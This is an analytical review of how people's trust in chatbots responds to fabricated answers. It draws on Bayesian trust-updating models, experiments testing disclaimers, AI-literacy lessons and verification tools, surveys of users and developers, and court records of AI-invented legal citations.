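Suppose two users expect a chatbot to be right 95% of the time. One bases this on 20 answers' worth of evidence (19 right and 1 wrong), and the other on 2 answers' worth (1.9 right and 0.1 wrong). Both then discover a fabricated claim.

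| | 20 answers' worth | 2 answers' worth |
|---|---|---|
| Before the error | 19 / 20 = 95% | 1.9 / 2 = 95% |
| After one error | 19 / 21 = 90% | 1.9 / 3 = 63% |
| After ten correct answers | 29 / 31 = 94% | 11.9 / 13 = 92% |
| After 19 correct answers | 38 / 40 = 95% | 20.9 / 22 = 95% |

The same error lowers the first user's trust by 5 points and the second's by 32, and both reactions are reasonable. The second user's trust falls further because they had little reason to expect 95% in the first place. It also recovers quickly, because each correct answer adds a lot to what little they knew. Both users need 19 correct answers to get back to where they started, since one error in 20 answers is a 95% success rate.

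If n is the total amount of evidence (s + f), the changes are

fall after an error = trust / (n + 1)

rise after a correct answer = (1 − trust) / (n + 1)

At 95% trust, an error therefore moves the estimate 19 times as far as a correct answer does. People often react more strongly to a machine's failures than to its successes, and part of this follows from having expected success, without any special bias against machines. The formulas also imply that, given the same amount of evidence, people who trust a system more will lose more trust when it fails. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) reports this pattern in people working with a robot.

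Guo and Yang let errors and successes carry different weights, because people may count an error as more than one piece of evidence. If our two users count each error as three, the first user's trust drops to 83% and the second's to 38%. With that weighting, their trust in a chatbot that is right 95% of the time will settle at about 86%, however long they use it.

### Errors the user never sees

The model changes its estimate of trust only when the user learns whether an answer was right. Guo and Yang assume that this happens immediately after each task. This is reasonable when a drone reports a threat in a photograph, because the user can look at the photograph. But someone who asks a chatbot about a medieval treaty may never find out whether the answer was right. If the user makes no judgment either way, s and f stay the same, and so does the estimate.

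Perhaps more often, the user finds a fabricated answer plausible and counts it as correct. Suppose a chatbot is right 80% of the time and a user notices one in four of its errors. The user sees 5 errors in every 100 answers and counts the other 95 as correct. Even if they do the arithmetic perfectly, their trust will settle near 95% with enough use, and more experience will only make them surer of that wrong estimate.

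A similar calculation may explain why people in the experiments without feedback resisted false answers but went on trusting the chatbot. When a person and a chatbot disagree on a two-option question, the chance that the chatbot is right is

t(1 − p) / [t(1 − p) + (1 − t)p]

where t is the person's trust in the chatbot and p is the probability they give to their own answer. (This assumes that the two make their mistakes independently, and it leaves out the arguments that each side offers.) Someone who is 90% sure of an answer and trusts the chatbot at 95% should conclude that the chatbot is probably right, with a chance of about 68%. To this person, the disagreement looks more like their own mistake than the chatbot's. A trusted source is hard to discredit with private doubts, and it takes something from outside, such as a correct answer or a missing reference, to settle the matter.

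### How people compare with the model

Under the model, some of the behavior that Jones and colleagues observed looks less foolish. After four errors in a row, the user with 20 answers' worth of evidence would still estimate the chatbot's accuracy at 19/24, or 79%. In the first experiment, people's average confidence in their last answer was 21%, on a scale the researchers treat as running from a pure guess to certainty. On a two-option question, that is roughly a 60% chance of being right. Combining the 79% and the 60% gives the chatbot a 72% chance of being right about the disputed question, so an experienced user could reasonably follow it, as 61% of participants did. A user who started with only 2 answers' worth of evidence would estimate the chatbot's accuracy at 32% after the same four errors, and should keep their own answer.

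The switching in the third experiment is harder to justify. People were nearly certain of their answers, and even the experienced user should have given the always-wrong chatbot only about a 9% chance of being right, yet 21% of people switched.

The bets in the experiment by Dhuliawala and colleagues differ from the model in the opposite direction. If we judge the confidence score round by round, it had been a useful guide in 10 of 15 rounds (67%) when the errors stopped and in 55 of 60 (92%) by the end. Bets should have risen considerably, but they hardly rose.

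One possible reason is that the model doesn't account for the order of errors. It treats the system's ability as fixed, so five errors in a row count the same as five scattered over an hour. To a person, a sudden cluster of errors suggests that something has broken and could break again. That inference is sensible with chatbots, because companies replace the underlying models every few months and old evidence goes out of date. Order also mattered in the Salerno experiment, where early failures reduced trust in ChatGPT more than late ones did.

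People also differ a lot in how their trust changes. In *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (Chung and Yang, 2024), 130 people completed 100 trials with an automatic threat detector that was right 62–70% of the time. After each trial, they saw whether the detector had been right and rated their trust in it. The ratings of 91 people changed smoothly, much as the model predicted. The ratings of another 14 swung widely, and the remaining 25 people distrusted the detector throughout.

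Chung and Yang call the largest group Bayesian decision makers, which slightly overstates the result. They fitted the model to each person separately and updated it after every trial, so a close fit shows that trust changed gradually but not necessarily by the right amount. With the model's average settings for this group, one early error would lower trust only from 64.4% to 64.0%. These people were new to the detector, yet they behaved as though they had already watched it for well over a hundred trials. They also gave failures slightly less weight than successes, whereas most of the 39 people in Guo and Yang's data gave failures more weight.

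For the 25 distrustful people, by contrast, a failure weighed about 15 times as much as a success. They looked at the images themselves in 78% of trials, compared with 51% in the largest group. The extra checking did not make them significantly better at detecting threats, and it took time away from a second task, steering a moving circle with a joystick. Their total score was 11% lower.

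## Warnings, lessons and checking tools

Telling people that chatbots sometimes fabricate usually changes their trust less than showing them that a particular answer is false. When people learned that an answer was fabricated or manipulative, their trust often fell by about a point on a seven-point scale. The standard disclaimers under a chat window often have no measurable effect. These results come from different experiments, and researchers have not yet compared people given a general warning with people who caught the same chatbot fabricating. Checking tools and lessons that include practice look more promising than disclaimers, but the evidence for them also has gaps.

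### Disclaimers on true and false answers

In a German experiment published in 2026, 508 adults imagined that a friend had asked them about sunscreen containing nanoparticles, then read a conversation about it with a fictional chatbot called ChatAI. Half of them also saw a disclaimer that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and might be of poor quality. This group did not rate ChatAI as significantly less trustworthy or its information as significantly less credible than the other half did. The differences were between 0.1 and 0.15 standard deviations, and the experiment had a 92% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3. People's existing attitudes toward chatbots mattered far more than the disclaimer.

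Many participants may have paid no attention to the disclaimer, since 55% failed a question about what they had been told. But excluding those who failed did not change the result.

Everything ChatAI said about sunscreen was correct, so a large drop in credibility would have been a bad outcome. The disclaimer did not make people much more suspicious of a true answer, but the experiment did not test whether it would have helped them reject a false one.

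To find that out, researchers have to attach the same warning to true and false answers. Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) did this in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, with 419 Americans and answers from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. Each person rated 18 answers to general questions. Six were true, six contained minor fabrications and six contained major ones. In one set, the true answer was "white". The minor fabrication changed it to a pale violet, and the major one to a neon green that space agencies were supposedly keeping secret. For about half the participants, every answer came with a warning that it might contain inaccurate information.

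| Average rated accuracy, from 1 to 5 | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| True answers | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Minor fabrications | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Major fabrications | 2.56 | 2.30 |

The warning lowered the ratings of false answers but did not change those of true answers, so people became slightly more discerning without becoming more suspicious in general. The gap between the average ratings of true and false answers grew from 1.05 points to 1.29. But people still missed most of the minor fabrications, rating 32% of them as inaccurate with the warning, compared with 25% without. They were also just as likely to "like" or share false answers, although they clicked "dislike" a little more often.

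The experiment's conditions favored the warning. Participants had to rate the accuracy of every answer, which people rarely do when they are using a chatbot to get something done. Two thirds of the answers were false, so the warning was more justified than it would be with a current chatbot. Nahar and colleagues add that their participants, who were mostly educated and used to technology, may have been better than the general population at telling true answers from false ones.

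### Why the same warning can help or hurt

Because a warning that appears with every answer does not identify which ones are false, it can help people tell true answers from false ones only if it leads them to use what they already know or to look for more information.

Suppose a user expects a chatbot to be right 90% of the time, and a warning lowers this to 70%. Some answers fit what the user knows, and a true answer is five times as likely to fit as a false one. Others clash with it, and a false answer is five times as likely to clash as a true one. On some subjects the user knows nothing. Bayes' rule then gives these chances that an answer is right:

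| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Fits what the user knows | 98% | 92% |
| User knows nothing about it | 90% | 70% |
| Clashes with what the user knows | 64% | 32% |

Before the warning, a user who accepts any answer that is more likely right than wrong will accept everything. Afterward, this user will reject only the answers that clash, which are the ones most likely to be false. This improves the user's discernment, similar to what happened with the general questions.

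A more cautious user, who wants to be at least 80% sure, was already rejecting the answers that clash. After the warning, this user will also reject every answer on unfamiliar subjects, true or false. This general suspicion may be sensible for a question about medication, but it doesn't make the user any better at spotting fabrications on unfamiliar subjects. Liu and colleagues' participants, who knew almost nothing about quantum encryption, were in a similar position and believed whichever label they saw.

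Asking people to be skeptical of AI advice can lead to worse decisions. TRR 318, a German research center, describes an experiment by Peters and Scharlau in which people classified images with advice from an AI that became less accurate during the session. Calls for skepticism did not improve people's performance and tended to make it worse. The AI wasn't a chatbot, but its users also had to decide which advice to doubt.

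### Discrediting the source and correcting the claim

A longer warning can explain why AI fabricates, and a correction can tell people that what they have just read is false. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in two experiments with 1,223 Americans. Most participants read a misleading article in favor of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and high earners benefit everyone. ChatGPT wrote the article and the researchers edited it. Participants then rated from 0 to 10 how much they agreed with statements about the theory and how much they trusted AI-generated information.

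In the first experiment, some people saw ChatGPT's own disclaimer after the article: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." It had no significant effect on their trust or their agreement with the theory. Others first read a 174-word passage explaining that AI systems reproduce human biases and can't distinguish accurate information from inaccurate. They trusted AI-generated information less, but the article influenced them just as much. A passage praising AI had no significant effect on either measure.

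For the second experiment, the researchers had ChatGPT invent evidence. The new article cited a nonexistent Professor Michael Roberts as finding that tax incentives had raised innovation and patent filings by 30%. The warning was also longer, at 301 words, and described this kind of fabrication, including fake statistics, quotes and studies. Instead of the warning, some people read a 77-word correction after the article. It said that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading and the evidence largely incorrect, and it summarized criticisms of the theory. Another group got both the warning and the correction.

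The published test statistics imply roughly the following differences from people who read the article alone, in standard deviations:

| | Trust in AI-generated information | Agreement with the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Warning before the article | −0.4 | −0.25 (not significant) |
| Correction after it | no significant change | −0.36 |
| Both | −0.7 | −0.65 |

With both, people agreed with the theory about as much as a control group who had read only a neutral introduction to economics. With either one alone, the article still had some influence.

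People could therefore trust AI less and still believe what it had written. Spearing and colleagues suggest that these readers knew too little about economics to find the flaws. Even someone who has learned that AI invents experts can't tell from the text alone whether Professor Roberts is real.

The correction lowered agreement but not trust, which is surprising because trust fell so much in the experiments with labels and live warnings. This is possibly because the correction criticized the article's arguments without blaming AI. The trust questions were also about AI-generated information in general, and the participants had only read an article, not asked a chatbot for help. Among people who had read the warning, however, the correction lowered trust further. They may have seen the article as an example of the problem they had just read about. If so, a general warning may affect how much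 people learn from a fabrication they discover later.

The correction had a larger effect on agreement than the warning (0.36 versus 0.25), but the difference was not significant. The statements also measured opinions about taxes more than belief in the fabricated evidence, and someone could stop believing in Professor Roberts and still favor tax cuts. Nobody read an accurate article labeled as AI-generated, so we don't know whether the warning would have made people reject accurate information too.

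### A four-minute text and a two-hour workshop

Lessons can cover more than warnings do, but reading about fabrication may not be enough. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave 36 Estonian high-school students eight math puzzles, each with a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution. Half the solutions were wrong. Beforehand, 19 of the students read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it well. The text included screenshots of real hallucinations and took an average of 4.3 minutes to read. The other 17 students read only a brief introduction to ChatGPT.

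| | Introduction only | Full lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted | 81% | 63% |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 56% | 49% |
| Discernment | 25 points | 14 points |

Only the drop in acceptance of correct solutions was statistically significant. At face value, the lesson increased students' rejection of good advice more than their rejection of bad advice.

The study is too small to show whether the lesson changed discernment. Puppart and Aru doubt that the lesson made students suspicious of ChatGPT in general, because students would then have accepted fewer wrong solutions as well. But students may have done so, since the results are compatible with anything from a 27-point fall in the acceptance of wrong solutions to a 13-point rise. Students who declined ChatGPT's solution also went on to solve the puzzle themselves, so some may have declined it because they wanted to do their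 own work, not because they thought it was wrong.

The lesson doesn't seem to have made students examine the solutions more closely. Both groups took about 1.6 minutes per puzzle to decide whether to accept ChatGPT's answer. In one solution, ChatGPT calculated that an object weighed −200 grams, yet 19 of the 36 students accepted its answer. Those who had read the lesson did not feel significantly better informed about ChatGPT's limitations than the others, possibly because all the students already knew about them.

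A longer lesson with practice had better results. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) tested a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. Students in grades 8 and 9 learned why chatbots give wrong or incomplete answers and discussed common faults in chatbots' responses. They then practiced in small groups, writing a prompt (the request a user types), judging the chatbot's answer and improving the prompt when necessary.

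Two days after the workshop, 116 students used a chatbot to solve six science problems; 76 of them had attended the workshop and 40 had not. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of these prompts were poor because they left out important information. Students from the workshop accepted 51.5% of the poor prompts, compared with 66.7% in the other group. They accepted good prompts almost as often as the others did (74.4% versus 79.2%, not a significant difference). After using a poor prompt, they asked the chatbot a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the other group. They were also more inclined to judge the chatbot's answers differently depending on whether the prompt was good or poor.

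Students who took the workshop did modestly better, averaging 11.4 out of 20 on their final answers, compared with 10.3 in the other group. They were not significantly better at telling good prompts from poor ones, as measured by d′, a signal-detection measure. Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop mainly made students more likely to act when they noticed a problem. The students' questionnaire answers about AI, including those on trust, hardly changed. In the economics experiments, by contrast, a warning changed what people said about AI without significantly changing whether they believed the article.

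The workshop was much longer than the Estonian text and included practice. The French students could also question the chatbot, while the Estonian students had only a screenshot. The most important difference is that Clerc and colleagues did not test whether students accepted false answers or checked facts against other sources. A poor prompt usually produces a vague or incomplete answer, and a student can see what is missing by looking back at the problem, but a fabricated answer may have nothing visibly missing. The workshop might therefore have done little to help the Estonian students reject ChatGPT's wrong solutions.

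The French study also had a weaker design than Puppart and Aru's, which assigned students at random. The school's timetable determined which classes attended the French workshop, and another 27 students attended but missed the test. The two groups may therefore have differed in science ability or motivation from the start.

A lesson can also teach people which questions to avoid asking a chatbot. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues tested a short animation and a set of images about using ChatGPT for health questions. They analyzed data from 592 Australians who had used ChatGPT and had no university education. In an earlier analysis of the trial, with 599 people, intention to ask ChatGPT higher-risk questions averaged 3.12 out of 5 in the control group, 2.69 after the images and 2.42 after the animation. Intention to ask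 lower-risk questions did not change.

Both lessons also lowered trust in ChatGPT, but people became more cautious only where mistakes could do more harm, which is more useful than distrusting every answer equally. People only reported what they intended to do, though, and those who have watched an animation about the risks know which reply the researchers would prefer. Avoiding risky questions also doesn't help anyone recognize a false answer to a question they do ask.

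### Tools for checking an answer

A checking tool can give people information about the specific answer they are reading, which a general warning can't. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test an AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question and received false information, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. The researchers randomly gave each person one of four versions of the assistant. One had no checking tool, and another had only a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. The third had a button that people had to click to check whether evidence supported the answer. In the fourth, the button was optional, and nearly half of the people offered a choice used it, according to McVerry.

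Trust fell only among people who clicked to verify, not among those who just saw the icon. Those who clicked were also less likely to accept the false claims as accurate.

People with the optional button chose whether to click it, so part of that comparison is self-selected. Those who already doubted the ginger claim had more reason to check it. Suppose half of users are wary and rate the assistant's credibility at 3 out of 7, while the rest are trusting and rate it at 5. If only the wary users click, the clickers will average 3 and the others 5, even if the tool has no effect. The clickers will also average a point lower than the group without a tool, which includes both kinds of people and averages 4.

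A fairer comparison is between everyone who was offered the button and everyone who had no tool, because chance decided who was in which group. In the example, both groups average 4, which correctly shows that the tool does nothing. If checking really lowered the clickers' ratings by a point, the group with the button would average 3.5. Dividing the half-point difference by the share who clicked gives the effect of checking on those people:

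0.5 / 0.5 = 1 point

This assumes that the button doesn't affect people who see it but don't click. That is plausible, since merely seeing the warning icon did not lower trust.

The version with the required check largely avoids the problem, because both wary and trusting people had to click. Comparing that group with the group without a tool therefore gives better evidence that checking itself lowers trust. But it doesn't show how many people would check in everyday life, because the participants had one answer to consider and a button beside it, while a real conversation may contain dozens of claims. Research that Yazan and colleagues cite found claims worth checking in 88% of utterances in information-seeking conversations.

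In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who trusted chatbots more checked less, so the people who most need an optional checking tool are likely to use it less than others do. A required check reaches everyone, but users may start clicking through it without reading, as many people do with cookie notices.

Checking helps only if the source is reliable. Yazan and colleagues describe five experiments by Aslett and colleagues in which people who searched online about false or misleading news articles became 18–22% more likely to rate them as true. A built-in tool may do better than an open search if it leads people straight to reliable evidence.

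Because the health assistant gave everyone false information, any loss of trust counted as an improvement. Without true answers for comparison, the experiment can't show whether the tool helped people tell true answers from false ones. A tool that marked a true answer as unsupported might lower trust just as much, as the mistaken labels did in Liu and colleagues' experiment. Even accurate signals can lower trust, since people trusted AI search answers less when highlighting showed how certain the system was.

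### How strong the evidence is

In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed research on how people respond to false answers from chatbots and other AI advisers, focusing on systems that companies, hospitals and other organizations offer to the public. They conclude that general warnings are among the easiest measures to adopt but have the weakest and most mixed effects. They describe an experiment by Kıyak and colleagues in which the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not significantly change how medical students used its diagnostic advice.

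All 18 studies in the review's main table measured reliance in some form, but the reviewers count only six that examined verification and two that examined skepticism. They define skepticism as recognizing that an answer may be wrong or need checking. Researchers therefore often can't tell whether a warning changed a decision because people became doubtful, checked the answer or simply preferred their own. They also can't tell whether a warning failed because people overlooked it, or because they had doubts but found nothing wrong.

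Much of the evidence also comes from other situations. One study used a maze puzzle with simulated AI advice. Another measured how far GPT-4 changed people's political opinions in a debate, and introduced no errors. Studies of customers or patients using a real organization's chatbot are rare. The table omits Nahar and colleagues' experiment, among the more favorable to general warnings, and the lessons and checking tool described above. The review's conclusion about warnings still fits the sunscreen and economics experiments.

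More specific warnings seem to work better. Blanchard and colleagues cite work by Cabrera and colleagues, who told people where an AI system tended to fail. This helped people detect errors and rely on the system more appropriately in three kinds of task. Puppart and Aru cite an experiment by Chiang and Yin in which people relied less on a model's wrong advice after reading that the model did worse on unfamiliar data.

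This kind of warning tells people which answers to doubt, so it can improve their discernment even when they know little about the subject. Someone who learns that a chatbot often invents citations in niche fields but rarely makes mistakes about basic chemistry can check the citations and accept most of the chemistry. But such advice would need regular updates, because error rates differ between chatbots and change with each new model. None of the studies in the review compared different kinds of content in the same experiment, so we don't know whether people are naturally more careful with medical claims, numbers or citations than with other answers.

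## What everyday users report and do after meeting fabrications

Outside experiments, most people who notice a chatbot's errors seem to keep using it. Some say they trust it less, and many stop using it for the kind of task where it failed. This evidence comes from surveys, interviews and court records, which cover real use over months or years. But users were not randomly assigned to encounter errors, so these sources are a poor guide to what the errors caused.

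### Trust after a remembered error

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, a study from December 2025, reports on an online survey of 192 people from the previous winter. Almost all respondents lived in Germany or Switzerland, and 187 used chatbots. Of these users, 49% said hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20% reported a small loss and 31% a large one.

The 49% who reported unchanged trust include people who had never knowingly met a hallucination. Only 68% of users said they had met one, while 18% said they had not and 14% weren't sure. If everyone in the last two groups reported unchanged trust, only 25% of the people who had met a hallucination did so (17 of the 68 percentage points). If no one in those two groups did, the figure would be 72%. The true figure is probably closer to 25%, since people who have never noticed an error have less reason to lose trust.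 But a few people lost trust during the survey itself, when they saw its example of a hallucination. One of them had used ChatGPT to summarize many texts and wondered whether to stop using it altogether.

The answers also depend on memory. Nobody had measured these people's trust before their first hallucination, and those who are wary now may exaggerate how naive they used to be. Respondents could report only the errors they had noticed. Among people who had met hallucinations, 58% said they recognized them by poor content, such as inconsistent or plainly wrong answers. A survey like this would rarely capture a well-written summary with one invented finding.

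People reported less change in their use of chatbots than in their trust. Only two participants described cutting back on chatbots as a supporting tool, and one who had become "a bit suspicious" still used ChatGPT as much as before. Most of the questions were open-ended, so others may have cut back without mentioning it.

Of the respondents, 38% said they always verified what a chatbot told them, 51% said they did so selectively and 11% said they never did. Yet some who said they always verified also accepted chatbot summaries unchecked. They may not have thought of a summary as something to verify, and checking one properly means reading the original, which is the work they wanted to avoid. The 38% figure is probably too high. The study cites an international survey in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking it, and participants in the experiment by Ding and colleagues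 looked at fewer than one citation in ten.

A quarter of the participants said they checked more when a mistake would matter more. One put their trust at 100% when a wrong answer was fine, and at 70–80% when the answer had to be correct. These figures make little sense as estimates of accuracy, because a chatbot does not become less accurate when the user needs the answer for an essay. The user needs to be surer before acting on it. The researchers interpret such answers as calibrated trust, but adjusting trust to the stakes is different from adjusting it to the chatbot's accuracy, and they had no record of how often the chatbots had been right.

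### Less use for the task that failed

*Banal Deception & Human-AI Ecosystems* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 220 ChatGPT users in Britain and the United States, all of whom had noticed "banal deception" in its answers. The term means false or misleading information from a system that has no intention to deceive. Afterward, 54.1% kept using ChatGPT as before, 38.6% cut back and 7.3% stopped.

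The study recruited only people who had used ChatGPT in the past six months. This left out anyone who had given it up earlier, so the figures probably understate how many people quit. The study also left out people who had met false answers without noticing. They had no reason to change their habits, so the share who cut back was probably smaller among ChatGPT users in general. Many participants were also reacting to milder problems than fabrication, since 54% reported oversimplified answers and 42% outdated ones.

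People who said they verified every answer tended to cut back on using chatbots, while those who verified only sometimes tended to keep using them. This is only a correlation, but it may be because checking everything uses up much of the time that a chatbot saves.

Zhan and colleagues then interviewed 12 of the participants in early 2024. Eight had reduced their use of ChatGPT for the task where it had misled them, and one of them had "gone back to Google after an initial enthusiasm". But only four of the eight said they trusted ChatGPT less. Two reported no real change in trust, and the other two, a university lecturer and a robotics engineer, had come to trust it more as they discovered its advantages. Those last two are examples of what Lee and See call functional specificity. With so few interviews, we can't say how common this is.

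The researchers conclude that errors make people more cautious, while the tool's advantages raise their trust. That increase in trust is reasonable only if the advantages are related to accuracy. For example, a chatbot's skill at writing emails is little reason to believe its citations.

Only one interviewee, a solicitor, checked almost every response in detail, but even the solicitor admitted that with unfamiliar material, "I would take [ChatGPT's response] as the truth." As in the German-speaking survey, someone who generally checked responses did not always do so. The solicitor skipped checks when least able to spot an error.

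These figures are mainly of historical interest. Most participants used ChatGPT once a week, and chatbots have since become more accurate and harder to avoid at work.

### People who get news from chatbots

In an August 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 15% of American adults said they get news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% a year earlier (Haner, 2026, *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*).

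| How often adults get news from chatbots | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Often | 2% | 3% |
| Sometimes | 7% | 12% |
| Rarely | 16% | 20% |
| Never | 75% | 65% |

Among people who ever get news from chatbots, 57% said they come across inaccurate information at least sometimes. That is about a fifth of all adults. More than half of those who get news from chatbots do so only rarely, so many of them have little experience to judge from.

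Pew asked about information that people *think* is inaccurate, which is not quite the same as fabrication. This may include true news they didn't want to hear, and it leaves out the false claims they missed. According to Plainspoke (2026), a newsletter that summarized the results, 29% of these users find it easy to tell what is true, 36% find it difficult, and 34% are not sure.

Many people probably keep relying on chatbots despite the errors they see, but comparing the 2025 and 2026 figures can't confirm this because the users are not all the same people. The share of adults who ever get news from chatbots grew from 25% to 35%, so at least two in seven of the 2026 users are new. Anyone who stopped getting news from chatbots after catching an error now counts as a non-user.

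Such changes can hide a loss of trust. Suppose 100 users rate their trust at 5 out of 7. During the year, half of them catch a fabrication and drop to 4, and 20 of those quit. Meanwhile, 50 newcomers arrive with an average rating of 5.5. The next survey then includes 50 users at 5, 30 at 4 and 50 at 5.5, an average of 4.96. Trust seems almost unchanged, although half of the original users lost a full point. Only repeated surveys of the same people, including those who quit, would reveal the loss.

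People also meet AI answers without choosing to. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% of adults in the same Pew survey said they see these summaries at least sometimes. Plainspoke puts the share who see them often at 59%, up from 45% in 2025. Of those who have seen the summaries, 58% trust them at least somewhat, up from 53%. Trust therefore rose modestly along with exposure, perhaps because the summaries improved or because people who only recently began to see them are more trusting. The trust figures also combine people who have found an error in a summary with people who never have.

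### Software developers: more use, less trust

Developers are useful to study because they often find out quickly when an AI tool is wrong, as did the participants who received feedback in the experiments by Jones and colleagues.

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys tens of thousands of developers every year. Its *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. But the share who trusted the tools' accuracy fell from 43% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, according to Rowe's *Survey* (2025). In 2025, 46% distrusted it and only 3% trusted it highly, according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026). Developers' most common complaint was output that was "almost right". In the 2025 survey for Solidity, a specialized programming language, 88% of the 1,095 developers who responded used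 AI tools at least monthly and 45% distrusted the output.

Stack Overflow's latest survey, *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), reports that more than 87% of respondents had some level of trust in AI output, "a huge increase from 31% last year". This may not show a recovery in trust, because the answer options published for 2026 are about when people trust AI rather than how much.

| Answer in 2026 | Share of 14,304 respondents |
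|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

The 87% combines every answer that begins with "I trust it". Someone who trusts AI output only when it is easy to verify might well have said in 2025 that they distrusted its accuracy, so much of the increase probably comes from the new answer options. Favorable attitudes toward AI tools, which should be easier to compare, rose only from 60% in 2025 to 62% in 2026. Trust may have grown somewhat as the tools improved, but these surveys can't show by how much.

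The most popular answer helps to explain why people use tools they distrust. If checking is quick, a tool can save time even when it is often wrong. Suppose a job takes T minutes by hand, asking the AI and checking its answer takes c minutes, and the answer is right with probability p. If it turns out to be wrong, the developer does the job by hand after all. Using the AI saves time on average when

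c + (1 − p)T < T, or p > c / T

For a 30-minute job with 10 minutes of asking and checking, the AI needs to be right only a third of the time. A developer who expects half of its answers to be wrong will spend an average of 25 minutes per job and save five. If asking and checking take 25 minutes, though, the AI has to be right at least 83% of the time to be worth using. Faster tools and easier checks can therefore increase use while p, the developer's trust, stays the same or even falls. (The calculation assumes that the check catches every error and that a wrong answer is worth nothing.)

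Conversely, people who like AI use it more. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 71% of daily users viewed AI favorably, compared with 62% of all respondents. Daily use may have improved their opinion of AI, or people who disliked the tools may have stopped using them daily. The survey also offers a little evidence that users check AI answers, since 16% of respondents visited Stack Overflow more often to look up the sources behind them, though this was fewer than the year before.

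Among the general public, too, chatbot use can grow without enthusiasm. In June 2026, *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High* (Southern, 2026) reported that about half of US adults use chatbots, but more expect AI to hurt society than to help it. That expectation isn't evidence of low trust in chatbots' answers either, because a person can hold it and still trust a chatbot's answer about train times.

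### Invented citations in court

Court records show what people did without relying on anyone's memory. In 2023, a judge in Manhattan penalized two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief full of cases ChatGPT had made up. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) notes that courts worldwide have since issued more than 2,000 decisions involving material fabricated by AI.

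That count comes from a public database maintained by Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris. It contained 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). A separate British list, which the barrister Matthew Lee describes in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October.

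These counts cover only people who got caught. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, and does not try to track every fake citation. A fabrication enters the database only if the person filing it misses it, an opponent or judge notices it, and it appears in a decision that Charlotin finds. Nobody knows how many other filings contain fabrications, or how many people used AI and removed the fabrications before filing.

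Vaquill, a legal-data company, analyzed a copy of the database from October 12, when it contained 1,492 US cases. People without a lawyer accounted for 885 of them (59%). *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) notes that such people lack access to commercial legal databases and often don't know that AI can invent cases. They may not learn that anything is wrong until a court responds.

Lawyers have less excuse, especially since *Mata* became famous. Yet by Vaquill's count, US cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October 12. Public warnings didn't end the practice, but the rise doesn't show that lawyers became more careless or trusting. More of them use AI now. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used it at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Judges and opponents have also learned to look for invented cases,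 and Charlotin started the database only in April 2025, so earlier incidents were easier to miss.

The number of new cases began to fall in 2026. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. At that pace, the fourth quarter would end with about 200. The drop may shrink as more decisions come to light, because there has been less time to find those from the latest quarters.

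Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools. That is plausible, although *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites research that found no consistent fall in the rate of invented citations across eight generations of ChatGPT models. The newest model it mentions, GPT-5.1, did worse than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. But those models are now old, and the tools lawyers use may look up cases in a database. The errors may also have shifted from invented cases toward false claims about real ones, which a judge is less likely to notice. Or lawyers may be checking more, which is the only one of these explanations that involves a change in the users.

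An invented citation also doesn't prove that the person who filed it trusted the chatbot too much. Suppose a lawyer correctly believes that each citation has a 99% chance of being real. If the lawyer files a brief with 20 unchecked citations, there is about an 18% chance that at least one is fake. The lawyer's trust matches the chatbot's accuracy, but the lawyer should still have checked every citation because a court expects them all to be real.

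### People who do it again

Repeat offenders are the most relevant cases here, because a judge or opponent has already told them that their citations were fake. The database fields that Vaquill lists do not include earlier offenses, so there are individual cases but no simple count. Several filings with invented citations don't prove that a lawyer ignored a warning, because the lawyer may have submitted them all before anyone noticed. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* describes a California attorney whom a federal judge removed from a case over "inaccurate and fictitious" citations in three filings, but the attorney may not have been warned before the last one.

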